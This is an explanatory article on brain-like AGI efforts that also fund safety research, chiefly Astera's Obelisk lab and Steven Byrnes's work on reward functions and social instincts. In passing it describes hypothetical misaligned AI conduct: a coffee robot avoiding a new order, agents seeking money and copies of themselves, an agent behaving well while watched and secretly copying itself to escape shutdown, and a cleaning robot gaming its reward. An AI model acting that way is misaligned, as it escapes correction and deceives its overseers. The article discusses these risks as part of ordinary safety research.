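# Brain-like AGI projects that hosted alignment research: Astera's Obelisk, GoodAI and others

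## What brain-like AGI is, and why its builders rarely employ safety researchers

Brain-like AGI is a proposed form of artificial general intelligence whose algorithms for learning and deciding work on the same principles as the human brain's. The term applies whether engineers copy those principles from neuroscience or reinvent them independently. Several research groups have set out to build general AI this way, but as far as public records show, only a few have also paid people to study how to keep it safe. The main cases are the Astera Institute, a foundation in California, and GoodAI, a company in Prague.

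Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can, though definitions vary in how much they require. GovAI's *New Survey*, a poll of experts on AI safety and governance, defines AGI as systems that match or exceed human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks, a definition common in policy. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all say they aim to build such systems. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned safety researcher, sets a stricter standard in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026). His example is a machine that writes a business plan, founds a company and grows it over some years to a billion dollars in annual revenue, with no human stepping in. He does not count large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, as AGI, but he declines to say exactly where the line falls.

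Alignment is the problem of giving an AI goals that its makers, or humanity, would want it to have. It is part of AGI safety. *BI 151 Steve Byrnes* (2022), an episode of the neuroscience podcast Brain Inspired, defines safety as the AGI not doing something bad and alignment as the AGI doing what people want. Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more. For example, helping a robot plan further ahead is capabilities research, while studying whether a robot that plans further ahead will let anyone switch it off is alignment research.

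Byrnes treats brain-like AGI as a kind of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from reward, builds a model of the world and plans with it. For example, a child with a rough model of the kitchen can predict that if she reaches up, her hand will land on the hot stove. When she touches it, her model gains the prediction that the surface burns, and the pain makes her less inclined to reach for it. The next day she starts to reach again, foresees the burn and stops. If her father then tells her that the iron is as hot as the stove, she can use her model to foresee that burn too, so she leaves the iron alone without ever having touched it.

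A child doesn't have to be taught that pain is bad, because evolution gave animals a reward function, the part of a reinforcement learner that scores what happens and so shapes what the agent comes to want. In an AI, a programmer has to write it. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, became very good at winning because its programmers rewarded wins. If they had rewarded losses, the same algorithm would have become very good at losing. A learner with no reward at all would not behave well by default either. Byrnes points out that MuZero, a later DeepMind program that plans with a model it has learned, would emit random outputs forever if its reward function always returned zero.

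### Learning and steering

Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems according to which parts learn from scratch. A part that learns from scratch produces useless signals at first, like a neural network with random weights, and becomes useful only as experience changes it. He calls these parts the Learning Subsystem and says they make up more than 90% of the human brain by volume. They are mainly the cortex and striatum, but also include the hippocampus, amygdala and cerebellum. He calls the rest, mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem, the Steering Subsystem. It holds innate drives, runs some fixed reactions of its own, and supplies the reward.

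Everything the child knows about stoves is in her Learning Subsystem, and the reason a burn is unpleasant is in her Steering Subsystem. The same division would explain how similar learning machinery can produce very different animals. A squirrel's cortex and a person's may run much the same algorithm, yet the squirrel gets good at burying nuts and the person at winning other people's esteem, because their brainstems reward different things. Byrnes thinks intelligence depends on a very large Learning Subsystem. He cites the telencephalon, which mostly overlaps with the cortex and striatum and makes up 87 per cent of brain volume in humans, 45 in crocodiles and 22 in frogs.

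Researchers disagree about this hypothesis. Byrnes says that the computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly accepts that the cortex learns from scratch, while evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject this because they think evolution equipped the cortex with specialised modules. Outside alignment research, Asterisk's *the sweet lesson of neuroscience* is sympathetic to the division and calls Byrnes's account a "remarkable synthesis" of the literature. Its writer had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain.

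If the division between the Learning Subsystem and the Steering Subsystem is roughly right, a laboratory can work on them in either order. Research on the first makes an agent capable, and research on the second shapes its goals. One team might finish an artificial cortex, attach whatever reward function gives an impressive demonstration, and consider only later what goals the machine should have. Another might start with the reward function while the cortex is still poorly understood, as Byrnes does at Astera.

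Byrnes expects that an AGI would need a curiosity drive early in training, and perhaps an inborn tendency to attend to human speech, to learn enough to become general, so some steering research is also capabilities research. He does not think an AGI would need the drives behind compassion and fairness. His evidence is that high-functioning sociopaths, whose social instincts are very unlike most people's, still found companies and do science. On this view, a brain-like AGI could be fully competent and care about no one, and it would take less work to build than one that did care, because nobody yet knows how to write the missing drives into code.

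### What counts as a pairing

A pairing exists when one organisation or funder pays both for building general AI on brain principles and for work on making that AI safe. A safety institute that builds no AI does not qualify, nor does a laboratory whose founder has opinions about risk but funds no safety work. Commitment varies widely among those that qualify, so it helps to separate four degrees.

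Published statements are the smallest commitment an organisation can make, because they cost almost nothing and nobody has to act on them, though they may describe sincere plans. Outside contests cost prize money and bring in ideas from strangers, who seldom see the host's code. GoodAI, which had also published safety statements, ran a contest in 2018 on the race between AI developers. In-house fellows are paid from the same source as the builders and can spend years on one problem, but they may have no say over what the builders do. One example is Byrnes, whose profile on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, lists him as a research fellow at Astera. A safety team inside the lab is the largest commitment, because its members work on the lab's own system and may be able to change the design.

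These degrees measure how close safety research is to the system being built. They are a poor guide to the quality of the research, since a fellow who is free to direct their own work may well produce better research than a team that has to meet a product schedule.

Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020), in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*, looked for every active AGI project worldwide, brain-inspired or not, and found 72. They rated 18 as active on safety, 12 as moderate and 4 as dismissive. For the other 38, more than half of the total, they found no public engagement with safety.

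Some of the 18 projects may have had no safety staff, because a project could count as engaged by stating support for safety work done elsewhere. Susaro was among the 30 projects rated active or moderate, although it had acknowledged the risks of AGI and then dismissed them as implausible in a correctly built system. Fitzgerald and colleagues may also have missed some safety work, because they relied on public documents, mostly in English, and some projects may not have announced theirs. The count is six years old, so it is more useful as history than as a description of the field now.

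Their figures suggest some reasons why so few builders hired anyone for this work. The obvious one is size. Of the 72 projects, 53 were small or small-to-medium, and the smallest were side projects that took up less than one person's full working time, so they had no job to offer. Purpose may also matter. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 had active or moderate engagement with safety, compared with 4 of the 11 whose only stated goal was knowledge. These numbers are too small to be strong evidence, but they fit Fitzgerald and colleagues' complaint that academic projects tend to see AGI as an intellectual problem and disregard its risks. That attitude matters particularly for brain-inspired work, since much of it is academic. Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project, two of the four largest projects in the survey, were both academic efforts in Lausanne.

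### Jeff Hawkins and the map without a traveller

Another reason is that some builders have thought about the danger and do not believe in it. Jeff Hawkins is the clearest case. According to The Jim Rutt Show's *Transcript of EP 281*, Hawkins co-founded the computer companies Palm and Handspring, started a neuroscience institute in 2002 and founded Numenta in 2005 to study the neocortex, the large folded sheet that forms most of the human cortex. He has since set up the non-profit Thousand Brains Project to turn the resulting theory into working AI. He and Byrnes agree on a surprising amount, including the idea of a common cortical algorithm, a single learning procedure that runs with small variations across the whole cortex. Hawkins gave AI risk a large section of his book *A Thousand Brains* and discussed the alignment problem in Sam Harris' podcast episode *The Future of Intelligence*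 (2021).

Hawkins defines intelligence as the ability to learn a model of the world. He compares such a model to a map, which people can use for good or ill but which has no goals of its own. He thinks a neocortex, whether biological or artificial, likewise won't develop ambitions by itself, and that an intelligent machine will have drives only if its designers deliberately add them. He accepts that many machines will need goals, and he expects engineers to add safeguards, like the automatic braking in modern cars. Safety researchers worry that a machine could pursue a harmful goal and nobody could stop it. Hawkins thinks this could happen only if the machine accepted a first request and then ignored every later one, and also controlled enough of the world's communications, production and transport to defeat all attempts to shut it down. He considers both conditions improbable and sees no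 reason why anyone would build such a machine.

Critics usually concede that a cortex alone has no goals, but reply that nobody wants a cortex alone. Hawkins himself remarks that robots sent to do construction work on Mars would be no use if they lay around in the sunlight. A machine that carries a project through months of setbacks has to prefer some outcomes to others, so designers will add drives on purpose, and most goals make power useful. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If it can foresee that its owner is about to ask for tea instead, it has a reason to avoid hearing the new order, which would prevent the coffee from arriving. It does not have to disobey a later request, as Hawkins imagines, because it can stop the request from reaching it. Money, extra copies of itself and freedom from interference would help a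 machine with nearly any long-range aim, a pattern that safety researchers call instrumental convergence. Byrnes adds that the pattern arises from preferences about the future state of the world, especially weeks or months away, and that not every possible motivation includes them. He doubts that leaving them out is a practical way to safety, since he expects such a machine to accomplish little and to lose out to a rival firm's machine that has them.

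Hawkins's point about resources is probably the weaker part of his case. A program that can earn money, persuade people and copy itself to other computers does not need to control anything at the start. His point about designers is harder to dismiss, because they will choose the drives, and the coffee robot example does not prove that they must choose badly. Hawkins and Byrnes disagree about how hard it is to choose well. Hawkins writes as if sensible engineers will manage it as a normal part of design, whereas Byrnes calls it an open technical problem and says that no one, himself included, knows what code to write. Neither view can be tested yet because no brain-like AGI exists.

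Hawkins's colleagues still use the map comparison. In markellingsen's forum thread *Is the Thousand Brains Project creating mechanisms akin to the prefrontal cortex?*, a scholar of religion asked whether the project was attending to the brain's role in ethics. A staff member who signed as Viviane compared this to asking whether a map has ethics, and wrote that what happens with the models is up to the human user. One informal forum answer is weak evidence of how the project makes decisions, but it does show why a lab might never consider employing a safety researcher. If the lab sees itself as only making a map, it can regard other people as responsible for how the map is used.

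## How Astera pays for and organises AGI building and safety research

Jed McCaleb, who founded and funds the Astera Institute, shares Hawkins's enthusiasm for learning from the brain but is more worried about the possible consequences. In *Charting a path in a world with thinking machines*, the introduction to its AI work as it stood in November 2026, Astera accepts that there is a real risk of AI destroying what humans care about. McCaleb pays for both a team trying to build brain-like AGI and several people who study how to make advanced AI safe. The team building AGI works in Emeryville, California. Among the safety researchers, Byrnes works from Boston, and Seth Herd, a cognitive neuroscientist, works alone outside the San Francisco Bay Area. Simplex, the largest of the safety groups, has part of its team in London.

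### McCaleb's money

McCaleb made his fortune in cryptocurrency as the founder of Ripple and Stellar. Forbes estimated it at about $3.9 billion in March 2026, in an article carried by QOSHE as *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026). He started Astera in 2020 with his spouse, the biologist Seemay Chou, and describes his years in crypto as a detour from the AI work he had wanted to do all along. Among Astera's job notices from February 2026, *Senior Software Engineer* (2026) puts the institute's endowment at $2.5 billion, and *Research Scientist* puts it at more than $3 billion.

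McCaleb has committed $1 billion to AGI and another $600 million to neuroscience. None of the announcements gives a figure for safety research, so outsiders can't work out its share, but it is probably small. *Chief Operations Officer*, an Astera job notice from April 2026, lists a budget of $50 million to $100 million a year for the whole research programme, and a few fellows and one small research group would use little of that.

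Astera's staff don't have to raise money because one rich donor, McCaleb, funds them all. In a 2024 job notice, Astera told recruits that without outside funding they would feel no pressure to chase trends or make products. This removes one of the usual reasons for cutting corners on safety, since the lab has no investors waiting for a launch. But the builders and the safety researchers all depend on McCaleb's judgement, and no investor, customer or grant-maker can insist on safety work if he loses interest in it.

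### Obelisk's three research problems

Astera's AGI lab was called Obelisk for most of its history. Its mission, according to the 2024 notice, was to produce AGI "in a safe, socially beneficial way". The lab focused on three problems that brains handle well and AI handled badly.

Continual adaptation is the ability to keep learning in a changing environment. A person can learn to drive a van without forgetting how to ride a bicycle, but an ordinary neural network trained on a new task tends to lose what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting.

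Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions led to a reward. It is hardest when rewards are sparse and luck plays a part. For example, a cook who gets one compliment at the end of a six-course dinner has to guess which of several hundred small decisions earned it, and the guest may just have been in a good mood.

The last problem Obelisk wanted to understand is how an agent trained on small individual actions could come to plan at a higher level. Someone who decides to visit a friend abroad, for example, thinks about flights and dates long before thinking about how to move their legs.

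In Byrnes's terms, all three problems concern the Learning Subsystem. Credit assignment comes closest to his own work, but the builders took the reward as given and asked how an agent could learn from it efficiently, while Byrnes asks what the reward should be.

The team measured its progress with reinforcement learning tasks on which people still did much better than the best AI. It built the tasks on Minetest, an open-source game engine for block worlds, and ran its models on its own GPU cluster. Scientists had to be in the Berkeley office at least two days a week. Astera wrote on its 2025 Obelisk page, *Charting a path towards thinking machines*, that the team did not need to find funding, make a profit or publish results.

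### Who led the lab and what it built

Randall O'Reilly, the neuroscientist who agrees with Byrnes that the cortex learns from scratch, has been a Senior Scientist at Astera since 2021, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (O'Reilly, 2025). Public records don't show that he ever led the lab, and he remained a professor at the University of California, Davis, until 2023. He also took part in a project on how brain cells learn from errors, which Astera supported with $480,000 in 2021 and 2022. His research group, the CCN Lab, now gets most of its funding from Astera. The institute's *Team* page, still online in April 2026, lists him among the fellows.

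O'Reilly's main contribution to Obelisk may have been the researchers he had worked with. Kevin McKee was his postdoctoral researcher before joining the lab in 2022. Yicong Zheng, another Obelisk scientist, did his doctorate at Davis, according to his personal site, *Yicong (Alan) Zheng*, and wrote a paper with O'Reilly and McKee on how the brain's frontal areas control memory. Herd, now one of Astera's safety researchers, spent 23 years in O'Reilly's laboratory. Some of the builders and one of the safety researchers therefore have the same scientific training. O'Reilly had also worked on safety. He and Herd shared a $25,000 grant from the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with AI risk, to study whether brain-like motivational systems stay stable. In 2017 they and two colleagues published a paper on the safety of AGI modelled on the brain, though Herd has since written that it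 doesn't reflect his current beliefs.

In 2025 Obelisk listed two leaders, McCaleb as founder and board member and Gary Miguel as vice president of engineering. Miguel had managed engineering teams at Google and Microsoft, and he co-wrote one of the lab's papers, on how an agent can learn to explore. Astera gave nobody the title of chief scientist or head of research. Below the two leaders, McKee led a team of four engineers and four researchers from 2024 (McKee 2026).

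McKee's résumé is the best public record of how the work changed. Between 2022 and 2024 he built and tested spiking neural networks, whose units send brief pulses as real neurons do, and compared them with the best conventional algorithms. He also reproduced the results of MuZero and a similar agent, Dreamer V2. He then led work on a prototype agent that combined long-term memory, exploration and step-by-step reasoning.

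The clearest example of what this produced is *Thinking agents for zero-shot generalization to qualitatively novel tasks* (Miconi, McKee and colleagues, 2025), a planning experiment that tested whether an agent could solve a problem unlike any it had practised. The agent moves around a small grid. Zombies follow it, and it loses points when they touch it. It gains points when it picks fruit, when it kills a cow and when any zombie dies. Angels wander the grid and kill any zombie they meet. In the test, the agent starts among four zombies. It has one block, which it can use once, either to kill a creature or to break open a door. A cow is behind one door and the angels are behind the other, and the best plan is to let the angels out.

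During training the agent had met zombies, angels and doors, but never all of them in the same task, so it couldn't have learned this trick from practice. It ran three imagined attempts in a world model that the team had trained separately, then made one real attempt. To encourage useful imagination, the team kept generating new training tasks and selected the 10 per cent on which the agent's last attempt improved most on its first.

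It worked up to a point. As training went on, the agent did worse on its first imagined attempt and better on the real one, so the improvement must have come from the imagined attempts and not from better reflexes. Its score still levelled off well below the maximum of 8. The team also fixed the number and length of the imagined attempts in advance. During training these ran in the game itself, and the team used the learned world model only in the test. This is a modest result on planning in a very simple world.

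By late 2025 some of the same people had moved on to language models. In *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks*, Zheng, McKee and colleagues (2025) studied how an AI can answer questions about conversations that stretch over months. Most memory systems summarise a conversation in advance, which may discard details needed to answer later questions. The Obelisk team kept every message and trained Qwen, an open-weight language model, to search through them. They trained it on one long conversation and tested it on nine others. The trained agent got about 67 per cent of answers right, against 47 per cent when a model read the whole conversation. The untrained agent got 49 per cent with the search tools, so nearly all of the gain came from the training.

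McCaleb co-authored both papers, so he took some part in the science as well as paying for it. The memory paper shows how far the work had moved away from neuroscience. It uses a language model with a search tool rather than a spiking network, and Zheng and colleagues defended this design by citing the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's observation that general search and learning tend to beat hand-made designs.

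### From Obelisk to Neuro-AI

Over the following months, McCaleb turned the institute's focus back to the brain. Astera had already recruited Doris Tsao, a neuroscientist from the University of California, Berkeley, known for working out how the primate brain recognises faces. As Chief Scientist, she leads the neuroscience programme. McCaleb (2026) announced in *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort* on 25 February 2026 that George would become Head of AI, with more than $1 billion in funding for the effort over the coming decade.

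George had spent his career on brain-inspired AI. He co-founded Numenta with Hawkins and helped develop its early theory of the neocortex. He then co-founded Vicarious, which became famous for a program that learned from very few examples to read CAPTCHAs, the distorted text that websites use to keep out bots. Google's parent company bought Vicarious, and George came to Astera from Google DeepMind. Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla, another DeepMind scientist, arrived with him as Research Lead.

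Tsao's and George's groups are meant to guide each other's work. According to the Forbes article on QOSHE, the neuroscientists plan to fit mice with small brain implants and record their neural activity during tasks such as navigating a maze. They then hope to turn what they learn into code for new AI systems, and to use those systems' failures to plan further experiments on mice, monkeys and eventually people. McCaleb and George both doubt that scaling up transformers, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, will lead to AGI.

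Astera has changed the names several times. In September 2025, its *AI Researcher (Expert)* notice described Obelisk as the institute's AGI research lab. By February 2026, Astera was using the name for a wider programme in a notice for a job at Simplex, with three efforts called Neuro, AGI and Safety. In March the heading was *Neuro & AGI*, and "Neuro-AI" meant only the team building AI. By November Neuro-AI was the name of the whole division, which now consists of Neuro, AI and AI Safety. In documents from before 2026, "Obelisk" usually means only the team building AGI.

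The stated purpose changed too. In 2025 Astera presented Obelisk as one of many approaches that might help AGI turn out well. It now expects that, even in the best case, people will have to change to stay relevant over the next few decades, and it has made helping them do so the division's goal.

McCaleb, a board member in 2025, now has the more hands-on title of chief executive of Neuro & AGI. Astera's *Leadership* page of September 2026 lists him with George, the Head of AI Research, and Tsao. Nobody on that page has a safety title. The older team page included Adam Shai and Paul Riechers, who lead Simplex, among the institute's leaders. Astera may simply have shortened the list, since its head of fund investing is missing too. Miguel, the former vice president of engineering, appears on neither page.

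The division's exact size isn't public. Built In SF's profile of Astera listed 57 employees across the whole institute in April 2026, including staff in science funding, investments and administration. George told Forbes that he hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of the year. That would be several times the size of McKee's team, but Astera hasn't announced whether he reached that number.

### The terms on which the safety researchers work

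Byrnes began studying AGI safety as a hobby around 2019 and got his first grant to do it full time in 2021. In *My AGI safety research*, Byrnes (2025) thanks McCaleb and Astera for supporting him since August 2022. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous*, he described the job as "mostly independent reading and research". That fits Astera's published terms for fellows, whom it typically supports for several years to pursue their own projects with "maximum autonomy".

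He has used this freedom in ways that most employers would question. He spent years reading neuroscience to understand where compassion and similar drives come from, then decided at the start of 2025 that he knew enough to work on alignment directly. That January he spent a week on the genetics of personality because he had read a book about it, and he later found that this had helped his main research. At the end of the year he published his plans for 2026 and invited anyone who thought he should spend his time differently to say why.

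Byrnes doubts that profit-seeking companies will ever face immediate economic pressure to do the most important kinds of alignment research. A company would have to fix an AI that embarrassed it in front of customers, but it might have no commercial reason to study the motives of a machine that doesn't exist yet. If he is right, the research might not happen unless a foundation pays for it.

Herd joined him on similar terms. He left O'Reilly's laboratory in mid-2022. In *My research agenda and work* (2026), he reports a little over three years of full-time alignment work, all supported by Astera, so his arrangement probably began around early 2023. He studies how developers might turn language models into AGI by adding human-like memory and self-control, which makes his research more relevant to other companies' systems than to anything Obelisk was building.

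The Simplex team has a more formal place, leading the Safety effort within the division, and its new researchers are employees of Astera. Shai came to the team from experimental neuroscience and Riechers from the physics of information. Astera calls Simplex its largest effort of this kind on its *AI Safety* page of July 2026. Despite this formal role, Simplex is in practice closer to the position of the fellows than to that of a safety team inside the lab, the strongest of the four degrees of commitment. This is because it mainly studies the internal structure of existing neural networks and is only beginning to connect its results to neuroscience. On the public evidence, its members don't examine the systems that George's team is building.

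Byrnes and Herd were both still at Astera in 2026, and there is no public sign that either has left. Astera's *Steve Byrnes* page was online in May 2026. The evidence for Herd is his own post from that year, since the institute's team page doesn't list him. The AI Safety page mentions neither man. Their work may matter less to the institute than it once did, or fellows with their own projects may not count as part of a division's programme.

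Astera has published very little about anyone's obligations to the researchers, though it has described their freedom at length. It promises to assess possible harms as its research advances and to consider safety before releasing code or results, but it doesn't say who makes those judgements. Byrnes and McCaleb's builders can't direct each other's work, and no published rule requires the builders to show a design to Byrnes, Herd or Simplex, answer their objections or wait for their advice.

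### Whether the safety work changed what the lab built

Some guides have conflated Astera's AGI building with its safety research. *What is Obelisk's research agenda?*, an introductory page that was online in 2024, describes Obelisk as a lab focused on the safety of brain-like AGI. It credits the lab with two possible routes to alignment, both of which are Byrnes's ideas. Controlled AGI would plant chosen desires in the AI by monitoring and shaping its thoughts, and social-instinct AGI would get a reward function modelled on human drives such as compassion. Obelisk's builders focused instead on the problems of adaptation, credit assignment and planning, and in 2024 they were recruiting experts in long-term memory and learning to learn. This mistake makes the lab look as though it was designing its agents around a theory of alignment.

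There is no public evidence that the safety research changed anything the lab built. For example, McKee lists six preprints from his years at Astera, and Byrnes, Herd, Shai and Riechers did not co-author any of them.

The reward functions are more telling, since Byrnes studies reward functions. In the zombie experiment, the agent earned or lost points for a few obvious events. In the memory experiment, its score depended on whether another language model judged its answer correct and how closely its wording matched the reference answer, with a penalty if it never answered. These are sensible choices for small experiments. Byrnes expects builders to work this way in the early stages, when they can try a simple reward, switch the agent off if it misbehaves and try another, but he worries about what will happen when that stops working.

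Between April and July 2026, Astera expanded the list of research problems on its *Neuro-AI* page from the original three to six, none of which is about what an AGI should want. The new problems are which structures an AI needs to reason about things that didn't happen, how it can efficiently learn a model of the world with several layers of hidden causes, and what engineers can learn from the neocortex about learning from little data. These closely match the interests of George and Lázaro-Gredilla.

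McCaleb's public case for the project doesn't seem to come from Byrnes either. He told Forbes that people would have a better chance of understanding an AI that worked more like a human brain. Byrnes expects that a brain-like AGI would be badly misaligned unless someone invents techniques that don't exist yet. Both claims can be true, because an engineer might understand a machine's motives and still not know how to improve them. But someone who had based a strategy on Byrnes's research would presumably mention the risk of misalignment too.

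Influence could still have happened in private. Astera's researchers don't have to publish, and outsiders would probably never hear about a conversation that persuaded someone to drop a risky experiment. People at the institute have certainly talked about risk. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) gives the text of a lecture on the dangers of superintelligence that Michael Nielsen, another Astera fellow, delivered there four weeks before McCaleb announced George's appointment. Contact among the safety researchers has had clear results. Byrnes calls Herd a coworker and credits him with catching a critical mistake in a draft about social drives, which Byrnes then rethought and rewrote completely. No comparable account involving a builder has appeared.

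Byrnes may not want close contact with the builders. He would prefer AGI to arrive later, and he said on the podcast that if capabilities researchers are taking a wrong approach, he doesn't want to correct them. That limits how much technical advice he could comfortably give a lab that aims to build AGI. He writes for whoever first gets a brain-like system close to human ability, finds that the usual reward functions have become dangerous, and searches the published literature for something better. Those readers could be George's researchers or a group that has never heard of Astera, so he doesn't rely on persuading one particular team.

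## Steven Byrnes's research at Astera: what reward function should a brain-like AGI have?

The source code of a brain-like AGI will include a reward function. Byrnes doubts that the people who build the AGI will know what that function should be, and he has spent much of his time at Astera working on an answer they could look up.

Programmers may not look for a safe reward function at first. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes expects the usual trial and error with rewards to keep producing impressive demonstrations until an agent becomes good enough at planning to plan around the programmers. If such an agent expected them to switch it off, it might behave well while they watch and meanwhile copy itself to a computer they don't control.

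The original mistake in the reward could be small. A programmer who wants clever solutions has to reward results, and an agent that searches for clever ways to get results will also find loopholes. For example, a cleaning robot that loses points whenever its camera detects dirt could avoid the penalty by facing the wall instead of cleaning the floor.

Byrnes concentrates on the reward function because he thinks programmers will have little lasting control over anything else. A brain-like AGI would keep learning after its release. He compares it to a child who behaves one way around her parents, then moves to a distant city and takes up whatever habits suit her there. Programmers can design an AGI's childhood but not the world it will live in afterwards, so he advises them to mostly ignore the childhood when predicting what the AGI will be like years after its release. That may underrate upbringing,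 which many people would say has permanent effects.

### From innate drives to adult goals

In 2022 Byrnes put the problem as a scheme with three parts:

innate drives (X) + training environment (Y) → an adult agent with goals (Z)

Byrnes hopes for a science that could predict what an AGI will want from its reward function and training environment, so that engineers could judge a reward function before they built anything dangerous with it. Humans are an obvious case to learn from. Anyone can observe how children grow up and what adults want, but nobody has a full account of the innate drives that connect the two, which are the human equivalent of a reward function. If Byrnes could supply that account, the science would have at least one worked example.

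His more ambitious reason is that engineers might copy some human drives. People sometimes care about strangers, keep promises, and tell the truth even when it is against their interests. Byrnes argues that if humans can bring about a good future, sufficiently human-like AGIs should be able to as well, and that if humans can't, the situation is hopeless anyway. This is a reason to start from human drives, but it doesn't establish which humans to imitate. Byrnes accepts that some people are making the future safer and others are making it worse.

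Byrnes has never proposed copying all of human nature into an AGI. Nobody needs a machine with bloodlust, teenage angst or a craving for status. The environment would differ too, since an AGI would probably not grow up in a human body, in a human culture, at human speed. *Two paths forward*, part of his 2022 introductory series, also rejects the idea that raising an AGI in a loving family would be enough; a crocodile raised that way could still be dangerous to the family's baby.

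### Why a brainstem can't simply reward kindness

Some innate drives are fairly easy to explain. Nerves carry the taste of sugar to the brainstem, and evolution could wire that signal to a reward. Byrnes treats the explanation of hunger as a model. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes a group of neurons in the hypothalamus that produce the feeling of hunger, reward the cortex for getting food, and reduce fertility, growth and sensitivity to pain. Byrnes would like an equally concrete account of how people come to want others to like them.

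Social drives are harder because they depend on understanding. Suppose Ana winces when she reads a text message from her flatmate Ben saying he has broken his wrist. The marks on the screen don't resemble pain, so no simple detector in her brainstem could have responded to them. Her cortex understands the message, but it learned all its concepts from scratch. Byrnes compares its contents to an enormous database of entries such as "pattern 387294 implies pattern 579823", with no labels for what the patterns mean.

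Pattern 387294 might mean "Ben is in pain" in Ana's brain and "the bus is late" in her sister's, so evolution couldn't have put an instruction in Ana's genes to feel bad whenever that pattern becomes active. Yet some of these patterns reliably set off innate reactions. Explaining how this happens is called the symbol grounding problem, and Byrnes had been stuck on it since 2019. An AGI programmer who wanted to reward human happiness would face the same difficulty, because the machine would have learned its own concept of happiness and stored it somewhere without a label.

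### The answer of 2024, step by step

Byrnes published a possible solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024). As an example, Ben comes home from the hospital that evening with his wrist in plaster and his painkillers wearing off, while Ana is in the kitchen daydreaming about a holiday.

Detectors in Ana's brainstem respond to simple patterns in Ben's face, voice and walk, though they are sometimes wrong. Together they switch on a signal that Byrnes calls the "thinking of a conspecific" flag. A conspecific is another member of the same species.

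Ana's eyes and head turn towards Ben, and her attention follows. This reflex matters because her brain tends to link an innate reaction to whatever she is thinking about at the time. If she had still been thinking about the holiday, she might have learned to feel uneasy about beaches. Now her cortex is occupied with Ben, and her thought can draw on everything she knows about him, plaster casts and broken bones.

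The next step is the most original and probably the most doubtful. Ana's cortex has concepts for bodily feelings, which normally have to match the signals from her own body. Byrnes proposes that the flag withdraws attention from those signals for a fraction of a second. Her feeling concepts then settle on whatever best fits the rest of her thought, which is about Ben, so her concept of pain becomes active although nothing hurts. Byrnes calls this a transient empathetic simulation. It's much less than people usually mean by empathy, since Ana doesn't have to imagine the evening from Ben's point of view or suffer along with him.

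Ana's brainstem still has to read the result, which it does through what Byrnes calls a short-term predictor. This is a small learning circuit, usually in the striatum or amygdala, that predicts an innate reaction from the current thought. Throughout Ana's life, her concept of feeling bad has occurred together with actually feeling bad, so one of these predictors has learned to turn that concept into a signal her brainstem can use. Now Ben has triggered that signal, and because the flag is on, it counts as information about someone else.

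If this predictor learned during such moments, it would gradually stop responding, because Ben's pain repeatedly comes without any pain of Ana's own. Ana would then unlearn her compassion. Byrnes therefore proposes that the brain switches off learning in this predictor whenever a person's attention is away from their own body.

A different predictor can learn how Ben's presence usually affects Ana. Byrnes gives the example of an employee with a tyrannical boss called Zoe. One predictor learns that meetings with Zoe are stressful for the employee and prepares him for stress when she approaches. The other responds only if Zoe herself seems stressed. Without separate predictors, the employee's brainstem could not distinguish being afraid of Zoe from noticing that Zoe was afraid.

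Two more quantities decide what Ana feels about Ben's pain. One is a setting that runs from friend to enemy. The other is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that reflects how much seems to be at stake in the encounter. Byrnes draws all this as a wiring diagram, but while the flag is on it comes to roughly this:

reward ≈ friend-or-enemy setting × arousal × how good the other person seems to feel

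In an example with invented numbers, Ana likes Ben, so the setting is +1. He seems to be in a fair amount of pain (−0.6), and the stakes are moderate (0.5). The reward is −0.3, which is unpleasant and gives her a reason to fetch his painkillers. If she hated him, the setting would be −1, the reward would be +0.3, and she would enjoy seeing him in pain. If she liked him but he were her boss rather than her flatmate, and the stakes were 1, she would feel twice as bad as in the first case. Byrnes suspects the real relation is less simple, because very high arousal can be unpleasant in itself.

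Over many such evenings, Ana's brain assigns credit to the thoughts that came just before a reward, and she comes to want Ben's comfort for its own sake. The flag also has a predictor, so it can come on when she just thinks about him, which is why the text message made her wince.

The theory also limits what social instincts can respond to. They can react to what Ana thinks Ben is feeling, but not directly to what she thinks he is seeing or thinking. If she imagines him looking at a saxophone, her brainstem can't respond to the saxophone itself, because it evolved signals for pain, warmth and fear but none for saxophones.

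### Four social rewards

Byrnes found that the same circuit could explain why people want others to like them. Ana's detectors respond especially strongly when Ben looks her in the eye or says her name, and at those moments he is usually thinking about her. Her brain therefore samples his feelings most often when they are about her, so she learns to want Ben to feel good, and in particular to feel good about her.

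People differ in how much they want to be admired and how much they want others to be comfortable. Byrnes suggests that someone who barely notices a voice across the room but responds to direct eye contact would grow up wanting admiration more than other people's comfort. He thinks the reverse may happen in many autistic people, who notice others readily but may avoid eye contact because it is overwhelming.

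In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four kinds of reward, based on whether a person regards someone else as a friend or an enemy and whether that other person is thinking about them at the time.

| | The other person is thinking about something else | The other person is thinking about you |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: it feels good when they are happy and bad when they suffer | Approval Reward: it feels good when they think well of you |
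| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: it feels good when they suffer | Provocation Reward: it feels good to pick a fight with them |

Engineers could in principle leave out the bottom row by fixing the setting permanently at "friend". Byrnes thinks an AGI built this way would still have reason to stop bullies, because it would sympathise with their victims. But if it understood people's feelings by way of its own, it might be unable to recognise spite without ever having felt it. He allows that an AGI might need a little spite, perhaps only during training.

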